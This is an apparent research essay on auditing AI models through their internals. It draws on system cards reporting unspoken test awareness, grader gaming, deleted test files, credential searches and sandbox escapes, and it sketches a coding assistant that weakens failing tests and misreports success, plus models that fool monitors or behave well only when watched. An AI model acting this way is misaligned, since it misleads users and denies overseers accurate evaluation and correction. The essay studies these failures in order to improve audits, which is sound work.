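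In the second episode, the two tools' results appear to conflict. The features suggested that the model was secretly breaking a rule, while the verbaliser's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the results by proposing that the features track the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. That may be right, but an auditor who had only the feature labels could easily have reported deliberate deception.

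The tools again gave conflicting results for the deleted test file. The verbaliser's output mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for it. They trusted the verbaliser because it was so consistent, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. This is plausible, but the verbaliser may partly have been repeating the system prompt in that episode, which told the model that most of its reward depended on making failing tests pass. Repeated readings from one tool don't rule this out, since they could all share the same error.

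Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning about graders affected the model's behavior in either case, so the evidence is on the bottom rung of the ladder that Joshi and colleagues use. It supports a claim about what the activations contain, but not about why the model deleted the file.

### How often the model recognised a test

Anthropic states that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. Researchers removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then applied the verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. A language model judged whether the resulting text referred to a test.

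The figure depends on what counts as a transcript:

| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| One turn by the model | 7.6% showed awareness, usually unspoken; 9.4% were ambiguous |
| One conversation, as the model sees it | 28.7% showed unspoken awareness |
| One whole investigation, often with several conversations | A majority showed some |

The reported 29% therefore refers to conversations. It is higher than the figure for turns because a conversation counts if even one turn is aware. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of being aware, a four-turn conversation would contain at least one aware turn 27% of the time. The figure for whole investigations may be too high, since some of them ended with the auditor openly discussing evaluation.

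As a control, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model for programming. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed unspoken awareness of being tested, which is evidence that the verbaliser responds to something about the tests. But ordinary programming differs from the tests in subject and stakes as well as in being real, and Anthropic acknowledges that false suspicions might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

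The researchers also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. This second method gave less support, as its results were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's. The two methods agreed on some conversations, including one in which a user asked Mythos Preview to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused because of the danger of nuclear proliferation and did not mention a test, but the verbaliser described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

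Anthropic thought the rate was low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. But the average may hide a problem, because unspoken awareness was particularly common in tests where accurate results matter most: whether the model would resist being shut down, how it would act with great autonomy when the stakes were high, and what it would do on discovering wrongdoing. The researchers saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between these scenarios and others, but a difference could be hard to spot because the scenarios also differ in difficulty.

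### Suppressing the awareness

To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview. It used three directions, one for recognising a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for acting differently when observed. Researchers found each direction by subtracting activations on matched prompts. At each layer ℓ, they changed the activations from h to

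h′ = h − 0.1 c v,

where v is the direction at that layer and c is a constant that is the same for every layer. They chose c so that a strength of 1, instead of 0.1, would match the average size of activations in the middle of the model. Stronger steering began to produce degenerate output. As controls, they used directions from pairs of sentences with no relevance to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

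Suppressing the awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without steering. Steering might have made the older models worse too, so the gap could be wider if all three were steered. Neither comparison would establish how the new model behaves in real use.

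The result was much milder than the collapse of refusals that the same steering would cause in Model B. But a mild result is reassuring only if the steering removed the model's awareness of being tested. In Opus 4.6, according to thezvi, steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but often had little effect on unspoken awareness. A model that stops mentioning tests could still recognise them, in which case the steered test would measure much the same behaviour as the original one. An auditor should therefore recheck the activations in later layers after steering, as well as counting how often the model mentions a test.

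### Features that can work both ways

Anthropic also used steering to study destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete. Researchers cut real programming transcripts just before such an action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them repeatedly. Adding directions for calm emotions, such as "peaceful", made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Directions for frustration, paranoia, or careful personalities had the opposite effect. Even without steering, calm-emotion directions were more active than usual just before destructive actions.

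Few auditors would have expected a "peaceful" direction to be a danger sign. The causal test and the unsteered measurements support each other, which makes this one of the stronger findings in the card. The labels describe only the stories that researchers used to find the directions, so the finding does not mean that the model experiences calm.

A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was harder to interpret. In the episode where the model searched for credentials, both adding and subtracting this feature reduced the searching. Subtracting it led the model to try ordinary ways of doing the task without ever considering the search, while adding it led the model to recognise the search as unsafe and refuse. In some other episodes, adding a little of a similar feature increased the bad behaviour, but adding more made the model refuse.

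Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an action and disapproval of it. The ten emotion directions most similar to the unsafe-code feature were all negative, which supports this explanation, although the highest similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. If the explanation is right, a monitor cannot treat higher activation as a sign of greater danger, because the feature may be most active just before the model refuses.

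Researchers had the pretrained and post-trained versions of Mythos Preview continue the same transcripts from just before a misaligned action. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common after post-training, while concealment and destructive actions were slightly less common. The researchers mostly failed to explain these changes by looking at the model's features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and how much its activation changed had no clear relation to its effect. Searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour sometimes explained more.

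This problem differs from a feature disappearing, because the label "unsafe and risky code" could still describe the texts that activate the feature after its influence on the model has changed. Auditors would then need to repeat steering experiments on the next version, even if the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. This also limits what the case studies show about the Mythos Preview that customers received, because the researchers ran them on earlier versions.

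### From case studies to rates

Anthropic repeated its monitoring of internal features for Opus 4.7. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, also estimated how often the model reasoned about its grader during training. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. The verbaliser detected some awareness of a grader in about 5% of the episodes sampled, and signs of exploiting the grader in about 0.5%.

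The 0.1% figure is more comparable to the 0.5% figure, so the researchers found about five times as much of roughly the same behaviour with the internal method, not fifty times. The comparison is still loose because Anthropic counted some cases it considered harmless. The estimate could also be too low, since the researchers looked at only a fraction of the tokens in each episode. They concluded that monitoring written reasoning may not be enough to detect grader awareness reliably.

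A critic of the card questioned whether its tests measure what Anthropic takes them to measure (their construct validity). If the verbaliser is right, monitoring the written reasoning misses most of the behaviour. But the verbaliser may instead be picking up something that merely correlates with graders, in which case it cannot make up for the gaps in that monitoring. Anthropic has no independent record of a model's reasoning to settle which is true.

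Steering Opus 4.8 to suppress test awareness moderately increased cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception, unfaithful reasoning and important omissions. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that test awareness may make the model slightly more honest and thorough. Even on this favourable reading, the model would be somewhat less honest when it does not suspect a test. One of the irrelevant control directions also reduced mentions of testing about as much as the real ones did, so fewer mentions cannot confirm that the steering suppressed test awareness.

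In June, Anthropic began measuring both kinds of awareness in more detail with Mythos 5. It found significant rates of each, which the model did not always put into words, and internal signs that the model recognised reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic reported that the smaller Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but worse than recent Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports no new concerning alignment properties.

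Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model voices suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

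Anthropic gave models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may be more restrained than the earlier models, or it may be better at noticing that a task with no permitted solution is probably a test. Repeating the tasks while suppressing the models' awareness of being tested, and checking that the suppression worked, would help to distinguish these explanations.

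### What the findings changed

Internal evidence has affected training more clearly than release. Anthropic used it to find and fix some training problems, as with the missing deletion tool. It also used activation probes to monitor customers' use of Mythos Preview for cyberattacks. At first it did not block the requests the probes flagged, because only vetted organisations had access. Anthropic says it restricted access because the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

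Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for a 24-hour review before allowing staff to use it widely as an agent. The review included automated tests with the model's test awareness suppressed. It found no coherent misaligned goals, and the reviewers recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic said the review missed it partly because very long working sessions are difficult to imitate and partly because the worst behaviour was rare. Suppressing test awareness does not reveal behaviour that occurs only in situations the tests never create.

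Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives internal evidence a modest role. Its argument that earlier models lacked dangerous hidden goals rests mainly on their limited ability to hide such goals and the absence of warning signs in heavy use. Anthropic says the "limited amount" of white-box work on recent models provides further reassurance. It also accepts that a model could in principle decide never to risk getting caught, so many months of good behaviour would not prove that the model was aligned.

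In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than to anything found in the models' activations. Anthropic kept the "low" rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September.

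Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. One of the report's numbered claims is that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic now presents a new model's risk as a change from the last model's, and that the company considers this claim weakened by Mythos 5.2's greater capabilities. Anthropic kept its conclusion because it thought other evidence was sufficient. thezvi mostly agrees, but fears that a company that dismisses each small change separately may keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible.

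### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI has published research on model internals, including the studies of persona features and weight-sparse models described earlier. The persona study examined copies of GPT-4o that researchers had deliberately made worse, so it is closer to an experiment than to a pre-release audit.

OpenAI's release documents are shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" compared with those for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi objects more strongly to Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro because it describes many tests without giving their results, and finds several cases of the same practice in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5. These are one reader's judgements of the documents as a whole, and short documents don't show how much a company examines in private, though outsiders can only assess what companies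 publish.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to what it calls "pragmatic" interpretability. Researchers choose a concrete safety problem, find a way to measure progress on it, and prefer the simplest method that works. The team had found progress on full reverse-engineering disappointing, and in its own experiments on detecting harmful requests, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had done worse than simple probes.

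Anthropic's audits are pragmatic in much the same sense. Anthropic computes the steering directions by subtracting average activations, and it calls the verbaliser a non-mechanistic technique. Neither method identifies the steps by which Mythos Preview decides to delete a file or refuse a request. An active "concealment" feature can help an auditor decide where to look, but it is not a circuit, and nobody has shown that an inactive one would rule out concealment. The audits therefore don't supply the kind of acceptability predicate Hubinger wanted, and Anthropic does not claim that they do.

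### Checking the auditor

Anthropic chooses the concepts, trains the tools, selects the examples and has a commercial interest in the result. It has published embarrassing episodes, which counts in its favour, but readers cannot tell how the published cases compare with the unpublished ones. The risk update for Mythos Preview also has redacted passages. Anthropic has given employees the full text and promised it to some external reviewers, whom it asks to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. However, behavioural tests by outsiders would not reproduce findings about internal features.

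Claude models also do much of the checking. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged training transcripts, and the verbaliser for Mythos Preview began as an earlier version of the same model. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful ran the automated tests of Opus 4.8, with one questioning it and the other scoring its behaviour. Models from one family may share blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges. Having another company's model grade the same transcripts, and having people grade a random sample, would show how much the choice of judge matters.

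The error rate of the whole process is harder to estimate. AuditBench gives detection rates for its own planted faults, but its models and auditing agent differ too much from those in these audits for the rates to carry over. A developer could get a better estimate by planting faults in copies of the model it is about to release, mixing them with unaltered copies, and having a separate team run the usual internal audit on all of them without knowing which were altered. The results would show how often the audit misses faults of that kind and how often it reports faults nobody planted in the unaltered copies.

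## What a study of editing for safety must measure

Each editing study described earlier covers part of what a developer would need to know before relying on an edit. Meng and colleagues measured damage to neighbouring facts but did not retrain the edited models. Guo and colleagues retrained their edited models, but they edited facts about athletes and set no failure rate above which an edit would count as unsafe.

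*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from what regulators need and argues that an audit of a model's internals must satisfy eight requirements. In outline, experts in the field where the model works, such as medicine or law, define the safety properties. Technical auditors then locate and validate the relevant circuits, explain them in the experts' terms, and estimate how much the explanation covers. If someone corrects the model, the auditors verify that the correction persists and look for side effects.

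According to *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), current methods fail two of these requirements. They cannot automatically locate circuits at scale, or faithfully translate what they find into the experts' concepts and measure how much the translation covers. The second failure could mislead an expert into approving a harmful edit. For example, the paper describes a medical model with a neuron that is active for a patient aged 72. If an auditor tells a doctor that the neuron represents age, the doctor may ask to remove it to correct an age bias. But if the neuron represents risk factors in general, removing it also damages the model's legitimate assessment of risk.

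### Five measures of an explanation

The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes judging any mechanistic explanation on five dimensions:

- *Attribution faithfulness* is how well a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions. One measure is how much of the gap between two prompts a patch closes. In the opening section's example, the patched head closed 3 of 6 units, or 0.5.
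- *Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- *Stability* is whether the finding survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt.
- *Causal validity* is whether the components are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it.
- *Human interpretability* is whether people predict or repair the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it.

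Some of the survey's formulas for these need care. It defines necessity as 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to normal performance. In the opening example, ablating the head lowered the refusal score from 2 to −1, which gives a necessity of 1.5, even though 1 should mean fully necessary. An auditor could avoid this by using the refusal rate, which cannot fall below zero.

Specificity is

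|s(S, B)| / Σ |s(S, B′)|,

where s is the average effect of intervening on the components S, B is the target behaviour, and the sum covers the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablation changes the target by 3 units and each of two controls by 1, specificity is 3/5, or 0.6. With ten such controls it is 3/13, or 0.23, although the model and the ablation are the same. Specificity scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same controls.

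Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones, that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that measuring all five dimensions takes substantial resources. Their framework evaluates explanations and has no separate measure of whether a repair lasts, so a study of editing has to add one. The closest measure in the framework is checkpoint consistency, which compares findings across saved versions of a model.

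### What coverage is a share of

The survey's main measure of coverage for a circuit is the share of prompts on which intervening has at least a minimum effect τ:

Coverage(S, B) = P(|s(S, x)| ≥ τ), for prompts x that call for behaviour B.

Suppose a model's refusal score is 3 on each of 100 prompts, and ablating a head lowers it by 1 on 90 of them and leaves it unchanged on the other ten. The head covers 90% of the prompts if τ is 1 and none if τ is 2. If the auditor instead adds up the changes, the head accounts for 90 of 300 units, or 30%. All three figures are correct, so a report that gives only a percentage could make the same finding look strong or worthless. For methods that rebuild activations, the survey also measures the share of variance left unexplained and the share of performance recovered, and neither can be converted into a share of prompts.

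*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a guide to wording findings, illustrates how easily the units of a figure can change. It discusses work by McDougall and colleagues on a head in GPT-2 small. The head lowers the score of a word the model would otherwise repeat, which they call copy suppression. They reported that they could explain 76.9% of the head's *impact*. The guide treats this figure as a share of tested cases, and objects to calling copy suppression the head's "main role" when the other 23.1% of cases are unexplained. But the number of unexplained cases can't be worked out from a share of impact.

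The guide's advice on wording is still good. It recommends naming the procedure and the prompts, and writing "a circuit faithful to this behaviour under this procedure" instead of "the circuit for this behaviour". It also warns that researchers often find some heads, name them after their apparent function, and soon write that the model computes that function, without new evidence for either step. An auditor following this advice would write that ablating a head stopped refusals on 460 of 500 exam-style prompts, and that nobody tested ordinary messages. The auditor would need further experiments before writing that the head detects danger.

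Coverage is measurable if the auditor states a set of inputs, a unit and a minimum effect. The set can include every input for a toy model with 16.8 million possible inputs, but for a language model the auditor can only sample from a defined kind of prompt. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts a similar limit in proposing that the field aim to localise failures, intervene on them predictably, and certify that the intervention preserves desired behaviour "on bounded domains".

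No such figure can support a claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that making such claims credible is a largely unsolved problem, even for models with public weights.

### From a stated fault to an edit

An invented example can show what a full study would involve. A coding assistant sometimes weakens a failing test until it passes, then tells the user that the code works. Its developer wants to remove this behaviour by editing the weights.

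The developer first asks experienced programmers to define the fault and set a limit. They decide that the model may weaken the test in at most 5% of tasks where its code fails one, both immediately after the edit and after further training. They also decide which abilities the edit must preserve. The developer writes all this down before anyone looks for a circuit, because a team that has just measured 7% will find it easy to argue that 10% would have been acceptable. The developer keeps the tasks for the final measurements separate from those used to find and edit the mechanism. On 300 of these reserved tasks, the unedited model weakens the test in 120 (40%).

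Next, the team searches for the responsible components several times, since repeated searches often return different circuits. It should also run the same method on a network with random weights, because a method that finds a "test-weakening mechanism" there would probably find one in any network. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* cites Sutter and colleagues' finding that a sufficiently flexible mapping between an algorithm and a network can achieve near-perfect interchange accuracy even when the network is untrained.

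Suppose the searches agree on a group of neurons that are active just before the model weakens a test. These neurons might represent that a test has failed, that the user is in a hurry, or that the test itself looks wrong. Barez proposes separating such explanations with inputs on which they make different predictions. For the medical neuron, these inputs are young patients with many risk factors and elderly patients with few. For the coding model, they could be a failing test with no deadline and a passing test with an urgent deadline. If the neurons represent failed tests, suppressing them could stop the model from detecting failures at all.

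The team then edits the neurons' weights. Barez writes that if an intervention based on a localisation fixes the problem, the localisation was correct. Hase and colleagues' edits worked in many layers, which is evidence against this. The team therefore makes edits of the same size at 20 random locations. If location made no difference, the edit to the located neurons would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20, just under 5%.

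The team also fine-tunes another copy on examples of honest reporting, using as much data and putting as much effort into choosing settings as it did for the edit. This comparison shows whether finding and editing the mechanism works better than fine-tuning.

### Measuring what the edit did

All versions then get the same harmless fine-tuning on programming documentation that contains no failed tests. The table gives the invented rates at which each version weakens tests.

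| Version | Before harmless fine-tuning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40% | 39% |
| Edited at the located neurons | 2% | 18% |
| Edited at random locations (average of 20) | 21% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned on honest reports | 3% | 27% |

Immediately after the edit, the model weakens the test in 6 of 300 tasks. The team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3.9%, which is within the 5% limit, so the edit passes. After the harmless fine-tuning, the model weakens the test in 54 of 300 tasks, and the edit fails. The edit did better than ordinary fine-tuning, and if it also beat every random edit, the study would be good evidence that the edit's location mattered. A research paper could reasonably report a success, but the developer still could not rely on the edit.

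Even a perfect score would have a limited meaning. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

If a study finds no failures in n trials, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore puts the rate below about 1%. The team would need 59 trials without a failure to support a limit of 5%, and about 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%.

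The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If the team made its 300 tasks by changing the variable names in ten originals, it might have little more evidence than ten trials would give, and ten trials without a failure only put the failure rate below 26%. If the model behaves well because it recognises the tasks as tests, as Model B would, then even a large number of successful trials can't establish how rarely it fails outside tests.

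The method used to check an edit should also be independent of the method used to make it. In one of Barez's examples, a doctor wants a model to stop using a patient's hair colour. An investigator model, similar to an activation oracle, supplies the training signal for changing the weights. The system then uses the same investigator to check whether hair colour still influences the decision. The medical model may have learned to produce activations that make the investigator answer "no" while still using hair colour. A better test would compare the medical model's recommendations for patient records that differ only in hair colour.

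### Side effects, backups and persistence

An edit can remove a fault by removing a useful ability. Barez notes that a model edited to stop assuming iron deficiency in one group of patients should still consider it in others. Similarly, the coding model should still update an obsolete test when a user asks. If it carried out 97 of 100 such requests before the edit and 71 after, the edit would be too broad, no matter how low the fault rate was.

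Detecting small losses requires larger samples. If the model scores about 70% on 300 general programming questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the team could not use that score to confirm a loss of less than 2 points. Giving both versions the same questions helps because the team can then compare their answers question by question.

Other components may also compensate for the edit (self-repair). The team should repeat its search on the edited model, and again on the version that returned to 18%. If the original neurons are responsible again, the fine-tuning has partly reversed the edit, and a larger change or a different constraint might help. If other components are responsible, strengthening the same edit probably won't help.

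The team also has to rule out that the documentation taught the model to weaken tests. It can do this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the fault. If that model's rate stays near zero, the 18% came from something the edit left behind. Researchers who planted the fault themselves can use the version from before they planted it, but there may be no such version if the fault arose naturally.

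One round of harmless training is only one kind of change, so the developer should also repeat the measurements after compressing the model, after training it for a customer's task and, if the weights will be public, after someone deliberately tries to restore the fault. Barez imagines experts making permanent corrections to a model, one fault at a time, and acknowledges that such changes can compound. If each later correction had an independent 5% chance of undoing an earlier one, the earlier one would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them. The developer would therefore have to rerun the old tests after each new correction.

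### Repeating the study and recording the result

Another team should then repeat the study. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion, and that circuit evidence does not yet meet this standard. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system", but a circuit account filed for this purpose would be of little use if a second analyst with the same model and tool would file an incompatible one.

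For an edit, the two teams don't need to find identical circuits. The second team could first check the measurements by testing the original edit on its own tasks. It could then make its own edit from the written definition of the fault. If the second team's edit kept the fault below 5% after fine-tuning and the first team's did not, an edit's persistence would depend on some choice that neither team had identified.

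Existing benchmarks cover parts of the protocol. *MIB* tests methods for finding circuits and causal variables on four tasks. It includes arithmetic and identifying a person in a sentence because researchers had studied these tasks extensively, and multiple-choice questions and a set of science questions because nobody had. This mix makes it harder for a method that works only on familiar circuits to score well.

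The survey by Barez and colleagues lists three other benchmarks, which compare methods for locating or changing something inside a model. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate the features of a given concept, AxBench tests steering towards a concept, and SAEBench tests SAEs partly through interventions such as removing gender bias. Meng and colleagues' CounterFact also measures side effects on neighbouring facts, and relearning tests measure persistence. A benchmark for safety edits would have to combine these measurements for the same fault and the same edited model, with a limit set beforehand.

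Results would also have to be easy to find and correct. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a proposal published at an Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference, describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because of the methods they used.

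Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms at any time. Useful practices from these discussions would become guidelines that experts check and the community can revise. Another system would link each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on. For example, if the first team had published only the 2% result, a later finding of 18% would appear beside it, and anyone whose safety argument relied on the 2% figure could see the problem.

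They cite a precedent in biology, the MIAME standard, which sets out the minimum that researchers must report about experiments measuring gene activity. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they don't want anyone to rely on the system until researchers have tested it in practice. They acknowledge that the platform would need many active contributors. It would also help less with closed models, because outsiders could comment on a developer's claim but not rerun the experiment.

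### Whether tests and retraining would be enough

Every figure used to decide whether the invented edit passed came from giving the model tasks and counting its failures. A critic could reasonably conclude that the developer doesn't need to understand the mechanism. The developer could try any remedy, retrain the model in several ways, and keep whichever version's failure rate stays below 5%. A second team could repeat this without agreeing on a circuit. Hase and colleagues' results also suggest that locating the mechanism more accurately would not necessarily produce a better edit.

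The critic is mostly right about this fault, because testers know how to provoke it and can easily write more tasks. Seth and Sankarapu concede this for bias and narrow capabilities.

The critic's method fails when testers cannot provoke the fault. Suppose the model weakens tests only when it expects nobody to review the code, and it recognises that every test task will be reviewed. It would score 0 out of 300 before the edit, after the edit and after harmless retraining, so the developer would have no reason to edit it and no way to tell whether an edit had worked. Retraining would reveal the fault only if it happened to make the fault appear in the test tasks.

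Evidence from a model's internals could help developers decide what to test. Seth and Sankarapu cite work on a "refusal cliff" in reasoning models, in which probes found that an internal signal for refusing dropped sharply partway through the model's reasoning. An ordinary test shows only that the model complied, while the probe also shows roughly when the tendency to refuse disappeared. A developer could use this to choose where to intervene and which prompts to write next. Similarly, if testers of the coding model found a feature for "nobody will review this", they could recreate that condition in their tests.

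With current methods, examining a model's internals may not help remove faults more reliably than behavioural tests and retraining alone. Researchers could test this by planting faults with hidden triggers and giving two teams the same time and computing power to remove them. One team would use only behavioural tests and retraining, while the other could also examine the internals. After further training, the people who planted the faults would measure how often each team's repaired models still failed when the triggers were present.
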